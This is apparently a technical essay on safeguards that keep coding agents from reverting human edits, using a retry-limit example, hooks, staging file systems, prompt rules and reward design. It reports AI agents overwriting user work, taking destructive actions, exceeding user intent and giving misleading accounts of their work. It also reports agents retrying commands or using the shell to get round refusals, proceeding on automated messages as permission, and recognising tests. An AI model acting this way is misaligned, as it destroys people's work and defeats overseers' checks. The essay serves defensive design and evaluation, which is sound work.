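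According to Zed's *Xanadu Was Waiting for Agents* (2026), DeltaDB identifies each operation by who or what made it and a Lamport timestamp, and keeps every version by default. It also records which operation produced each piece of text and what earlier state that operation built on. These records are nearly all a detector needs, but none of the three announcements describes a warning when an agent undoes a person's edit, so an agent would have to look up the history itself. As with Git AI, a change made by hand may also have no conversation to explain it.

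A more cautious design lets agents suggest changes but not make them. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025) built a Yjs editor in which agents reply only in comments (*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, presented at the CHI 2026 conference). A person has to click to append a suggestion or replace the selected text with it, because earlier research had found that co-writers can take an edit to their text as criticism. Thirty people in 14 teams used the editor for a week, mostly for their own writing projects. They could create agents with different roles and give them tasks that ran on request or automatically, for example when everyone had gone offline.

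The teams treated the agents as tools rather than colleagues and preferred to start them by hand. Only 7 of the 67 tasks they created had an automatic trigger. One participant said, "You're always afraid that some changes will happen to your documents." Of the 152 suggestions people used, 136 were replies to a person's comment. The other 16 came from comments that agents had started, although agents added 376 comments while running tasks. Some participants found these comments overwhelming and ignored them.

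If a person must click to accept each suggestion, an agent can't reverse an edit on its own, but the person can still accept a suggestion that undoes a co-author's work. People took about two minutes on average to accept a reply to their own comment and about an hour to accept a reply to someone else's, and the longest wait was almost 23 hours. Someone may have corrected the passage in the meantime, so the editing software would need to compare a suggestion with the passage's recent history when a person accepts it, not just when the agent writes it.

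Lehmann and colleagues didn't compare their editor with one in which agents edit directly, and they recruited mostly university staff and students. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, which is far weaker than current models. People might give a better agent more freedom, but about a quarter of the participants didn't feel in control of the text even though these agents couldn't edit it directly.

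## Make the editing tool warn, ask or refuse

When a detector reports that an edit would undo a person's decision, the harness has to act before the edit reaches the file. It can warn the agent, ask the person or refuse the edit. A few simpler safeguards work without a detector, and the simplest, the freshness check, is older than coding agents.

### Refuse edits based on an old copy

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use, has had a freshness check since the 1990s. The server labels each version of a document with an ETag, a short tag that changes whenever the document does. If `payments.py` were on such a server, the check would work like this:

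1. The agent fetches version A, which comes with the ETag `"a1"`.
2. The person saves version B, and the ETag becomes `"b2"`.
3. The agent sends its new version with the header `If-Match: "a1"`, which tells the server to save it only if the current ETag is still `"a1"`.
4. The tags differ, so the server saves nothing and returns error 412, "Precondition Failed".

The agent then has to fetch version B and redo its edit from there. Nobody has to lock the file while it works.

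On a local disk, a file's modification time can serve the same purpose as the ETag. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* describes two such checks in Claude Code. The first compares the modification time with the time of the agent's last read. It runs before the person sees a permission request, so that she isn't asked to approve an edit based on an outdated version of the file. A tool needs to check again immediately before it writes, because she could change the file while the request is still on her screen.

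Anthropic now documents a looser rule for Claude Code's Edit tool, which replaces one exact piece of text with another. If the file has changed since the agent read it, the edit still goes through if the text to be replaced matches the current file exactly and unambiguously, and if Claude Code can read the file without asking permission. The result then includes a note that the file contains other changes. Newer models can also edit a file they haven't opened, under similar conditions.

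In the payments example, this rule would have the following effects:

| The agent's edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting from version A, it replaces a passage that includes `MAX_RETRIES = 5` | Fails, because the file now has a 1, so the agent must read it again |
| Starting from version A, it adds logging after the last line | Goes through, and her 1 survives |
| Following an old plan, it inserts the function she deleted after a line that is still there | Goes through and undoes her deletion |
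| Having read version B, it replaces the 1 with a 5 | Goes through and undoes her edit |

Exact matching protects the text that the agent replaces, which is enough in most cases where the agent's copy is stale. A tool that rewrites the whole file has no old text to match, so it needs the strict check. Neither check helps in the last row, where the agent has read her edit and undoes it anyway.

### Tell the agent that the file changed

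A freshness check runs only when the agent tries to write, but a notice can reach the agent while it is still deciding what to do.

Claude Code adds such notices. Anthropic's documentation on prompt caching explained that editing a file leaves the copy already in the conversation unchanged. Claude Code appends a reminder that the file has changed, and the agent rereads the file if it needs to. The November 2026 version of the page still mentions file-change notices. Appending a reminder takes less computation than correcting the old copy, because any change to an earlier part of the conversation forces the model to process everything after it again. But the old text stays in the context window, where the agent may still follow it.

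As documented, the reminder shows that a file changed but not who changed it or why. The harness could add the old and new values, the author and the reason from the provenance record.

How the notice reaches the model also matters. Xu and Wu attributed their results to models ranking file contents below instructions. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how developers can add a message mid-conversation that ranks above the user's messages, and lists "files changed on disk" as one use. It advises stating what changed instead of giving a command, because Claude is trained to resist instructions that seem to work against the user.

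It also warns against putting outside text, such as raw tool output, into these messages, because the model would treat that text as an instruction from the developer. So a notice could state that a person changed the retry limit from 5 to 1, but the agent should read that person's comment beside the change through the ordinary file-reading tool.

Notices can also distract an agent. Syvokon and Bowers report in *agent: Less disruptive changed file notification* that when Zed announced a user's edits as a new user message at the end of the conversation, the agent would stop its work to read the changed files or reply with thanks for the information. They fixed this by labelling the notice as a service message and moving it earlier in the conversation, which made caching slightly less effective.

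### Keep search results from mixing versions

Some agents also learn about a project from a code index, a database of functions and the places that call them. An index takes time to update after an edit, and until then it may combine new source code with old records about that code.

Suppose the person deletes `resend_charge` and the line in `checkout.py` that calls it. The index might return the new source, without the function, along with an old record that `checkout.py` calls it. An agent could conclude that the function is missing and write it again.

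*Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, 2026) proposes preventing this by requiring every part of an answer to come from the same version of the project. While the index is updating, it must wait, answer entirely from the old version, or report that it has no answer.

Shi tested the rule in a program called Codetrip by editing copies of Gin, an open-source web framework, and querying the index at once:

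| Test | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 150 edits of five kinds, including renames and deletions | 2 unsafe answers (1 mixed, 1 invalid) | 0 unsafe answers |
| 30 renames, compared with two other indexes | Mixed answers in all 30 trials for each index | Mixed answers in 0 trials |

One of the two other indexes doesn't update itself in the setup Shi used, and Shi queried it before telling it to update. Shi also killed Codetrip partway through updates in 300 trials on two projects, and Codetrip recovered a complete, current answer every time. The median wait for a complete new answer after an edit was 0.75 to 1.2 seconds, depending on the kind of edit.

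Both unsafe answers came within a millisecond of the edit, so the 2 in 150 isn't an estimate of how often they occur in normal use, as Shi points out. The trials measured the index's answers, not what agents did with them. Even an up-to-date answer shows only that the limit is 1, not that somebody rejected 5.

### Give each setting an owner

Ownership rules can stop an agent from changing a value even when it has read the current one. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, has such a rule because people and automated programs often change the same settings. Its server-side apply feature records which "manager" set each field. If another manager applies a different value, Kubernetes rejects the request and names the owner.

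Suppose the retry limit is a Kubernetes setting that the person last applied as `payments-lead`. If the agent applies a configuration with the limit at 5, it gets a conflict, even if it read the 1 a moment ago. It can then respond in one of three ways:

- **Force the change.** The limit becomes 5 and the agent becomes its owner.
- **Leave the field out.** The limit stays at 1 and still belongs to her.
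- **Adopt her value.** The limit stays at 1 and they both own it.

A coding agent's harness should let only people use the force option. It should also give the agent its own manager name, because Kubernetes reports no conflict if the agent and the person both use the default one. Kubernetes checks for conflicts only on apply requests, so an ordinary update can still change the limit and take over its ownership. A deleted field has no owner, so the agent can add it back without causing a conflict.

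A harness can enforce ownership crudely, by blocking all edits to a file. Anthropic's guide to hooks includes an example that blocks edits to `.env` files, which often contain passwords, and to anything in the `.git` folder. That wouldn't work for `payments.py`, because the person wants the agent to add logging there. Giving her ownership of line 12 alone would be better, but it would still block harmless changes, such as moving the limit to a settings file. A detector flags only edits that would undo her change.

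Another option is to limit how often an agent may override the same person. ClueBot NG, a bot that removes vandalism from English Wikipedia, normally reverts the same editor on the same page no more than once a day. If the bot was wrong, the editor can restore the text without the bot repeatedly reverting it.

An agent could follow a similar rule. If the agent raises the limit to 5 and explains why, but the person changes it back to 1, the agent would need her permission to raise it again. The count of reversals should apply to each human edit and never expire, because her reason for choosing 1 will still apply next week. The rule can't prevent the first reversal, though, and the harness needs a detector to recognise the second.

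### Run the detector before each write

A pre-write hook is the natural place for the detector. In Claude Code, a hook on the `PreToolUse` event receives the tool's name and input before the tool runs. The Edit tool's input contains only the old and new text, so the hook has to apply the replacement to a copy of the file to produce the proposed version.

The hook can then respond in four ways:

| Response | Effect | In Claude Code |
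|---|---|---|
| Pass | The normal permission rules apply | No output |
| Attach | The edit goes ahead, and the agent receives the matching human edit | `additionalContext` |
| Ask | The person sees a permission request | `ask` |
| Block | The harness cancels the edit and gives the agent the reason | `deny` |

In pseudocode:

```
before_write(path, edit):
    current  = read(path)
    proposed = apply edit to a copy of current

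    match = detector.find_reversal(path, current, proposed)

    if the detector failed:
        return ASK("Could not compare this edit with your changes.")
    if there is no match:
        return PASS
    if the person has already approved this reversal:
        return PASS

    note = the old and new values, author, date and reason

    if the match is weak and the change is easy to undo:
        return ATTACH(note)
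    if the person is available:
        return ASK(note)
    return BLOCK(note)
```

For version C, the detector would find an exact reversal, and the person would see something like this:

```
This edit changes MAX_RETRIES from 1 back to 5.
You changed it from 5 to 1 on 3 March because
a second try can charge the customer twice.
Allow the change?
```

If she approves, the harness should check that the file still matches `current` before writing, because she may have edited it while the question was open.

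"Pass" should mean that the hook returns nothing. Claude Code also accepts `allow`, but this skips the usual permission prompt, so a detector that returned `allow` whenever it found no reversal would approve edits the person had wanted to see. If several hooks respond to the same edit, Claude Code follows the most restrictive response, so a detector's `deny` overrides another hook's `allow`.

The model has already written the edit by the time it sees an attached note, so the note can only prompt the agent to correct the file afterwards or mention the change in its reply. To make the agent reconsider first, the hook has to block the edit once and give the note as the reason. The wording probably matters too. In the experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, agents that saw the edit history overwrote each other's work more often, so the note should present the 1 as a decision with a reason rather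 than as another log entry.

A broken hook usually lets the edit through. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference* and the hooks guide, a script blocks a tool call by returning `deny` or exiting with code 2. If it crashes with some other error code and prints no valid decision, the tool call goes ahead, so the script needs to catch its own errors, as the pseudocode does. Anthropic's changelog (2026) lists an option, added on 3 November, that makes a failed hook block the action instead. It applies to hooks in the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents.

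Questions need an answer, and an agent may be working while nobody is there. Claude Code offers a few ways to handle this:

- A hook can return `defer` in a non-interactive session, which ends the agent's turn but saves the proposed edit so that a program can collect an answer and resume.
- A setting added on 6 November denies any tool call that would otherwise wait for permission, and the agent continues with the rest of its work.
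- People can set a time limit on the multiple-choice questions that the agent asks. When time runs out, the agent proceeds on its own judgment. A harness shouldn't treat that silence as permission to undo someone's edit.

### Cover writes that skip the editing tool

A hook on the editing tools isn't triggered when an agent runs `git restore` or uses `sed` to change the 1 back to a 5. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, covering confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses. Shell commands accounted for 65% of the damage. Blocking particular commands doesn't work well, because an agent can get the same result another way, such as by deleting a file with Python instead of `rm`.

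Anthropic's hooks guide suggests also running the hook on shell commands and using `git status` to list the files that changed, or scanning the project once at the end of each turn. But if `git restore` discards the person's uncommitted edit, `git status` no longer lists `payments.py` as modified. The scan therefore has to compare the project with its own snapshot from before the command, and it also needs that snapshot to put the person's edit back.

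A file system can see every write, whatever program makes it. Zhong and colleagues built one for agents, called YoloFS, as an extra layer on top of an ordinary Linux file system. It adds three controls:

- **Staging:** The agent's changes go into a separate area. The person can view them as a diff, then commit or discard them.
- **Snapshots:** YoloFS saves the state after each operation. After a command, the agent sees which files it created, changed or deleted, and can return to an earlier state. The abandoned changes stay in the history.
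- **Progressive permission:** The person sets rules for files and folders as the need arises. Work inside the project needs no permission in the default setup they tested, while access to files outside it triggers a question.

A test of YoloFS's staging and snapshots used 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a "formatter" that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 failed 10 of the tasks and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, and no extra instruction to look for damage, Claude Code noticed and reversed the changes in 8 tasks. It accepted them in the other 3, but they stayed in the staging area, where the person could still reject them.

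Those 3 scripts are the most relevant here. One deleted source code after copying it elsewhere, and the other two reset configuration files. The agent judged the resets to be a normal result of installing a program or fixing its configuration. It caught the conspicuous damage but accepted changes that looked plausible. Changing a retry limit from 1 to 5 would look plausible too, so the person would have to spot it in the diff herself unless a detector checked the staged changes and flagged it.

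Staging could also cause a reversal. When the agent first writes to a file, YoloFS copies the file into the staging area, and committing moves that copy over the original. If the person edits the original before the commit, the commit would presumably overwrite her change. A freshness check or three-way merge at commit time would prevent this.

On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with success rates of 99% and 98% respectively. Codex also averaged 0.4. Each task was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, so the results may not carry over to long sessions. YoloFS needed fewer responses than Claude Code because it asked about the files a command touched instead of the command itself. A detector's question should likewise describe the effect on the retry limit, not just show a shell command.

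### Count the false alarms

How often a safeguard should interrupt someone depends on how many of its alerts are real. Suppose 20 of an agent's next 1,000 edits would reverse a human decision. The detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it catches 95% of reversals, and it wrongly flags 5% of the other edits:

```
real alerts    = 95% of  20 = 19
false alerts   =  5% of 980 = 49
share real     = 19 / (19 + 49) = 28%
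```

The person would get 68 alerts, and nearly three in four would be wrong. The detector would also miss one reversal. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured how often agents reverse human edits, and the result is sensitive to them:

| Reversals per 1,000 edits | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 1% | 19 | about 10 | 66% |
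| 5 | 5% | about 5 | about 50 | 9% |
| 100 | 5% | 95 | 45 | 68% |

As agents get better at keeping human edits, a larger share of the same detector's alerts will be false, because there will be fewer real reversals to find. Reducing false alarms then helps far more than raising sensitivity. In the first row, perfect sensitivity would add only one real alert.

A second check could remove many of the false alerts. Claude Code's hooks can send a proposed edit to another model for a yes-or-no judgment, which might distinguish moving the limit to a settings file from changing it. If this check dismissed 80% of the false alerts and 5% of the real ones, about 18 real and 10 false alerts would remain, so 65% would be real.

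Asking people too many questions can leave them less protected than before. Zhong and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people facing hundreds of prompts in a session start to approve everything or turn the prompts off. Automatic approval or fatigue contributed to the problem in 80 of their 290 reports. In 31 reports, which may overlap with those 80, the person had approved a command without being able to tell what it would do.

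### Decide when to block

When most alerts are false, it makes sense to send them to the agent and ask the person only about the cases that matter most. The agent can easily read 49 unnecessary notes, but a person who gets that many unnecessary questions might stop reading them.

A notice is usually enough when the match is uncertain and the change is easy to undo. For example, the detector may flag an edit that moves the retry limit to a settings file and keeps it at 1. Blocking that edit would hold up legitimate work. A notice would prompt the agent to check the value and mention the move in its reply. If the edit turned out to be a reversal, the person would at least know about it.

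Blocking an agent's edit is justified when a mistake would be hard to repair. The person who made the original edit can fix the wording of a draft after reading the agent's reply, but a second charge on a customer's card has to be prevented. Blocking is also safer if nobody is available to answer a question, or if that person has already restored their edit once.

A refusal cancels the whole tool call, including any changes the person asked for. If the agent adds the new logging and sets the limit to 5 in one edit, she doesn't get the logging. Agents may also try to get around the refusal. Zhong and colleagues cite reports in which an agent could still write to a file through the shell after the harness had denied the edit. The refusal should therefore include instructions for finishing the task. In this case, the agent should keep the limit at 1, submit the logging by itself and tell her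 if it thinks the limit should change.

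## Instruct and train the model to keep human edits

A safeguard in the harness acts only after the model has written a bad edit. To make such edits rarer, a developer can add a rule against them to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends with every request. The company that makes the model can also train it to leave people's edits alone.

### Put the rule in the prompt

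In its prompt for Codex, OpenAI tells the model never to revert changes it didn't make unless the user asks. A prompt for Google's Gemini has a similar rule. Adding a rule like this requires almost no work, and it takes effect immediately.

It helps most when the agent can see that it's about to discard something. Before running `git restore payments.py`, for example, an agent can look at the diff, find a change it didn't make and leave the file alone. Other routes to a reversal are harder to cover:

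- **A stale copy:** Nothing in version A shows that anyone changed the limit, so the rule doesn't seem to apply.
- **An old plan:** The plan calls for five retries, so the agent has one instruction to write a 5 and another to leave the person's 1 alone.
- **A deleted function:** Writing `resend_charge` looks like adding code, not reverting a change.
- **A long session:** After compaction, the agent may no longer know which changes it made itself.

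The last problem is that an agent can't apply the rule at all without knowing who made each change. The harness could supply that information from a provenance record. Without one, the agent should assume that a person made any change it can't account for, even if that means leaving some of its own unwanted work in place.

The rule also doesn't cover what to do when a person's edit conflicts with the task. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added prompting to Codex CLI so that the model would clarify conflicting edits with the user before going ahead. A fuller instruction might look like this:

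```
Treat any change you can't account for as a person's decision.
Keep it unless the person has asked you to change it.
If the task can't work without changing it, ask first.
If nobody answers, leave it alone and finish the rest.
Don't rewrite code that a person deleted without asking.
If you do change a person's edit, give the old value,
the new value and your reason in your reply.
```

This wording is an example that a developer would need to test. The instruction belongs in the system prompt because compaction often drops prohibitions that appear only in the conversation.

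### How much an instruction helps

An experiment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some idea of what an instruction can add. OpenAI tested agents in realistic workplace applications, including email and project management. The tasks contained ambiguous requests, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be done safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction that lists when the agent must stop and get the user's approval.

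| Model | All unwanted outcomes, without the policy | All unwanted outcomes, with it | Destructive actions, without the policy | Destructive actions, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved the unwanted outcomes for all three GPT-5.6 models, but they still did worse with it than Astra did without it. The changes OpenAI made between the two generations, probably including changes to the training, mattered more than the policy.

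These results may not carry over to human edits, because most of the unwanted outcomes were things like unauthorised purchases and leaked data. OpenAI also trains its models to follow confirmation policies, so a new rule about human edits might have a weaker effect.

Another test in the same card suggests that agents handle explicit changes better than implied ones. It used dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on Astra. In one set of tasks, the agent's environment changed partway through, such as its permissions. The agent responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission.

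In a harder set, the agent worked through a chain of related tasks in one workspace. What it was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to infer the changes from records, earlier decisions and other clues. It went moderately beyond its task in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. OpenAI gives editing a shared document as an example of such a violation.

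The two sets differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose. Still, a hand edit is an implied decision. The person changes the 5 to a 1 without comment, and several tasks later the agent has to infer that the 1 still matters. A notice from the harness that she made the change, and why, makes the decision explicit.

### Train with a simulated user

Training changes the model's weights, so the behaviour doesn't depend on a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and a grader scores each attempt, or rollout. Training then makes the behaviour in high-scoring rollouts more likely.

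OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a rollout. OpenAI therefore trained the models with a "user model", a simulated user that made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them.

Applied to the payments file, a rollout could go like this:

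1. The training system asks the agent to write the payments code and log each payment.
2. The agent writes `MAX_RETRIES = 5` and starts on the logging.
3. The simulated user changes the 5 to a 1.
4. The agent returns to the file and either keeps the 1 or puts the 5 back.
5. The grader checks whether the agent reverted the change, and gives a reward if it didn't.
6. Training adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

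OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, and the GPT-5.3-Codex card describe the same training. None of the three descriptions gives the size of the reward or explains how OpenAI combined it with rewards for completing the task.

The simulated user's edits have to be ones that the agent is tempted to undo. A common training method runs the same task several times and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. Suppose there are eight rollouts, with a reward of 1 for keeping the edit and 0 for reverting it:

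| Rollouts that keep the edit | Average reward | Keeping it scores | Reverting it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | (none did) |
| 5 of 8 | 0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | (none did) | 0 |

In the first and last rows, every rollout's reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from it. A simulated user that only fixed spelling in comments would probably produce the first row almost every time. An edit that contradicts what the agent has just written is more likely to produce the middle row.

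The timing of the edits matters too. OpenAI describes edits made during a rollout, but the person in the payments example changed the limit between two requests, when the agent wasn't working. If training covered only mid-task edits, the model might learn to keep those but not an edit that was already in the file when it started. Rollouts with several requests and edits between them would cover both cases.

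The reward also depends on the agent not reverting an edit "during the course of the rollout". Taken literally, this would penalise even reverting an edit temporarily for a quick test. A grader that compared only the final files would allow this, even if the program charged a real card during the test.

### Two kinds of test

To see whether the training worked, OpenAI built a test of how well a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models on this test and on a harder one in which agents undo their own work. All the scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

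| Model | Destructive-action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The card barely defines these measures, but their names and the surrounding text suggest the following meanings:

- **Destructive-action avoidance** is the share of runs in which the agent doesn't destroy the user's changes or other data.
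- **Perfect reversion** is the share in which the agent undoes all of its own work and nothing else.
- **User work preserved** is the share in which the user's changes survive while the agent undoes its own.

Suppose the person has set the retry limit to 1 and the agent has added logging, and she now asks it to remove the logging. A perfect reversion removes every logging line and leaves the retry limit at 1. If the agent misses a few logging lines, it preserves her work but the reversion isn't perfect. If it restores the whole file from version A, it removes the logging but also undoes her change to the retry limit.

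OpenAI trained both GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex with the simulated user. Avoidance rose from 0.76 in the earlier model to 0.88 in the later one, but user work preserved fell from 0.18 to 0.08. Evidently, a model can improve at leaving people's edits alone in one kind of task and still get worse at protecting them when it cleans up.

OpenAI responded by training its agents to revert their own changes after long rollouts while protecting a simulated user's work. GPT-5.5 then achieved a perfect reversion in 52% of runs, up from 18% for GPT-5.4. If a perfect reversion always preserves the user's work, as the name implies, the two scores show where the improvement came from:

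```
GPT-5.4:  0.18 / 0.53 = 34% of runs that preserved the user's work
                        also undid exactly the agent's own
GPT-5.5:  0.52 / 0.57 = 91%
```

GPT-5.5 was much better at finishing the job but only slightly better at protecting the user's work, some of which was still lost in 43% of runs. OpenAI chose long, difficult sessions for this test, so the rate in everyday use should be lower. Even so, it makes sense not to rely on the model's memory. A harness that records each of the agent's changes could undo them itself, much as Yjs can undo only the changes from a chosen source.

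### GPT-5.6 without the cautious prompt

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI tested and released its previous models with extra prompting to stop them overwriting things. Those models' avoidance scores therefore reflect both the training and the prompt, and the cards don't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without this extra caution in the prompt, so that it could work more independently. The new card also reports a second score, which counts a run only if the agent avoids overwriting and completes a challenging task correctly:

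| Model | Avoidance only | Avoidance and correctness | Avoided overwriting but failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The last column is the difference between the other two. About half of the runs that left the user's data alone didn't complete the task, so the avoidance score can overstate how well the agents did. The agents may have failed because they were protecting the data, or because the tasks were hard. Only a comparison with the same tasks without the user's changes, as in SWE-Touch, could show which explanation is right.

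OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's, but the share of runs with an overwrite rose from 12% for GPT-5.5 to 17% for Sol. OpenAI also reports in the same card that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks, although this was still rare. You would expect both results from a model that works more independently. However, the card gives no margin of error for the overwriting scores, so they may also differ by chance.

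Scores from different cards aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 in April and 0.88 in July. OpenAI says its comparison figures come from recent versions of each model and may not match those it published earlier. The prompts also changed, and it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 kept its cautious prompt in July. According to the July card, OpenAI planted user changes and data where the agent might overwrite them, which the April description doesn't mention. The rise from 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore isn't a reliable measure of progress. The gap between Sol and Luna is more informative because both scores come from the same table.

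The safety and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra card don't report an overwriting score. Neither OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), nor its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has a heading for one under model safety. Astra's 0.0% for destructive actions in the workplace tests is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't describe planting human edits in those tasks.

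One of the newer tests is relevant to the safeguards in the harness, which work only if the agent accepts a refusal. Codex has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model can block risky commands. OpenAI started each test just after Auto-review had refused an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never tried to. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra hadn't been trained on it.

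### What a reward for not reverting teaches

If a developer rewarded a model only for not reverting human edits, the model could earn the full reward by doing nothing. OpenAI presumably also rewards its models for completing tasks, but a strong enough reward for not reverting edits would still push a model toward doing nothing.

Inaction can look like good behaviour in a test. When OpenAI tested whether Astra would respect warnings, the model kept pushing past them in 17.2% of runs with four minutes of simulated time and 15.0% of runs with a simulated year. OpenAI cautions that the lower figure may reflect less engagement with the task rather than more respect for the warning.

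Rewarding the model for not reverting human edits also teaches it to keep mistaken ones. If a person types 1 when she means 10, the model earns the reward by leaving the typo. Adding a reward for completing the task doesn't fully solve this. When the edit makes the task impossible, the model can earn only one of the two rewards, so it learns to pursue the larger one, whether or not the edit was right.

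The table compares these two rewards with a third that takes account of mistakes, disclosure and questions. The numbers are invented.

| What the agent does | Reward for not reverting | Reward for not reverting and completing the task | Broader reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a correct edit and completes the task | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps a mistaken edit, so the task fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |
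| Fixes a mistaken edit and tells the person | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Undoes a correct edit and tells the person | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Asks, then follows the answer | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 0.8 |
| Undoes any edit without telling the person | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The first two rewards give the model no credit for getting a person's permission to change her edit, because the grader checks only whether the edit is still there. They also give no credit for telling her about a reversal, so they don't train the model to disclose reversals rather than make them silently.

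The broader reward needs a simulated user whose edits are sometimes wrong, because otherwise a model can get a perfect score by never changing the user's edits. The training should also include edits that the user later withdraws and changes made by formatters, so that the model learns which changes count as decisions.

### When the model should ask

With the broader reward, the best choice depends on how likely the edit is to be a mistake. Call that probability *p*, and suppose the agent can complete the task only if the edit is correct or it fixes the mistake. The average rewards are:

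```
keep the edit              = 1 - p
change it and say so       = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1
ask, then follow the answer = 0.8
```

Keeping the edit is best when *p* is below 20%, changing it is best when *p* is above 90%, and asking is best in between. An agent might think there is a 40% chance that `MAX_RETRIES = 1` is a typo, so it should ask. If a comment beside the line explains why the value is 1, that chance might drop to 2%, and the agent should keep the edit. Recording the reason for an edit therefore saves the person from answering questions about it.

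The penalty for undoing a correct edit should depend on the harm it could do. If undoing the edit could make customers pay twice, for example, the penalty might be −9 instead of −1. Changing the edit would then earn an average of 10*p* − 9, and the agent should ask unless it is at least 98% sure that the edit is a mistake.

When nobody can answer, the agent should keep the edit unless *p* is above 67% with the original penalty, or above 91% with the higher one. This policy is fairly cautious but still lets the agent fix an obvious mistake.

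The penalty for asking a question, 0.2 in this example, stops the model from asking about every line. Without it, asking would never be worse than keeping or changing the edit, and the model could avoid all responsibility by asking constantly. If the penalty were larger than what the model could gain from the answer, it would never ask. The right penalty depends on how often people want to be interrupted, so a developer might set different penalties for someone working alongside the agent and someone who has left it to run overnight.

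When the model asks for permission, it also has to wait for a real answer. OpenAI summarises tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission for some actions, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised them as automated. In training, the simulated user should therefore sometimes give no answer or send an automatic "message received", and the agent should lose its reward for asking if it treats either as permission.

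### Reward honest reporting without paying for reversals

A reward for disclosure can backfire if the developer simply adds a bonus. Suppose completing the task earns 1, undoing a correct edit costs 0.5 and reporting the reversal earns 0.7:

```
keep the edit and complete the task       = 1
undo it, complete the task and report it  = 1 - 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2
```

If the model were rewarded for reporting reversals, it would learn to undo edits so that it could report them. It's safer to penalise unreported reversals, as the broader reward does. Reporting the reversal of a correct edit then always scores higher than hiding it, but never higher than keeping the edit.

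The grader also has to check that the report is accurate, or the model could pass by adding a vague warning to every reply. Training with a simulated user makes this fairly easy, because the training system has a record of exactly what the user changed. It can compare those changes with the final files to find any reversals, then check that the reply fully discloses each one. The grader should deduct marks for false or irrelevant entries, because a user could miss the one that matters in a list of twenty.

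Models differ in how honestly they report their work. One test in the Astra card uses coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading replies, such as claims to have completed or checked something when the agent hasn't. At the highest reasoning setting, OpenAI found misleading claims four times as often from GPT-5.6 Sol as from Astra. The test doesn't measure reversals separately, but researchers could build a similar one by planting a human edit and counting the replies that fail to mention its loss.

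### When the model recognises the simulated user

A model may learn to behave well only when it seems to be in training or under test. OpenAI reran more than 54,000 of its own past Codex tasks with simulated tool responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had fewer serious problems than Sol when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, but that check covers only awareness that the model puts into words.

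A simulated user could be easy to recognise if it always makes a single conflicting edit a few minutes into the task. Real people rename things, delete whole functions, fix one of two similar lines and leave the program half-broken partway through their work. Training on edits from real sessions, such as those in SWE-chat, would give the model a more realistic mix. A developer could also leave one kind of edit, such as deletions, out of training and then test whether the model keeps edits of that kind.

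## Test the records, the detector and the tool safeguards

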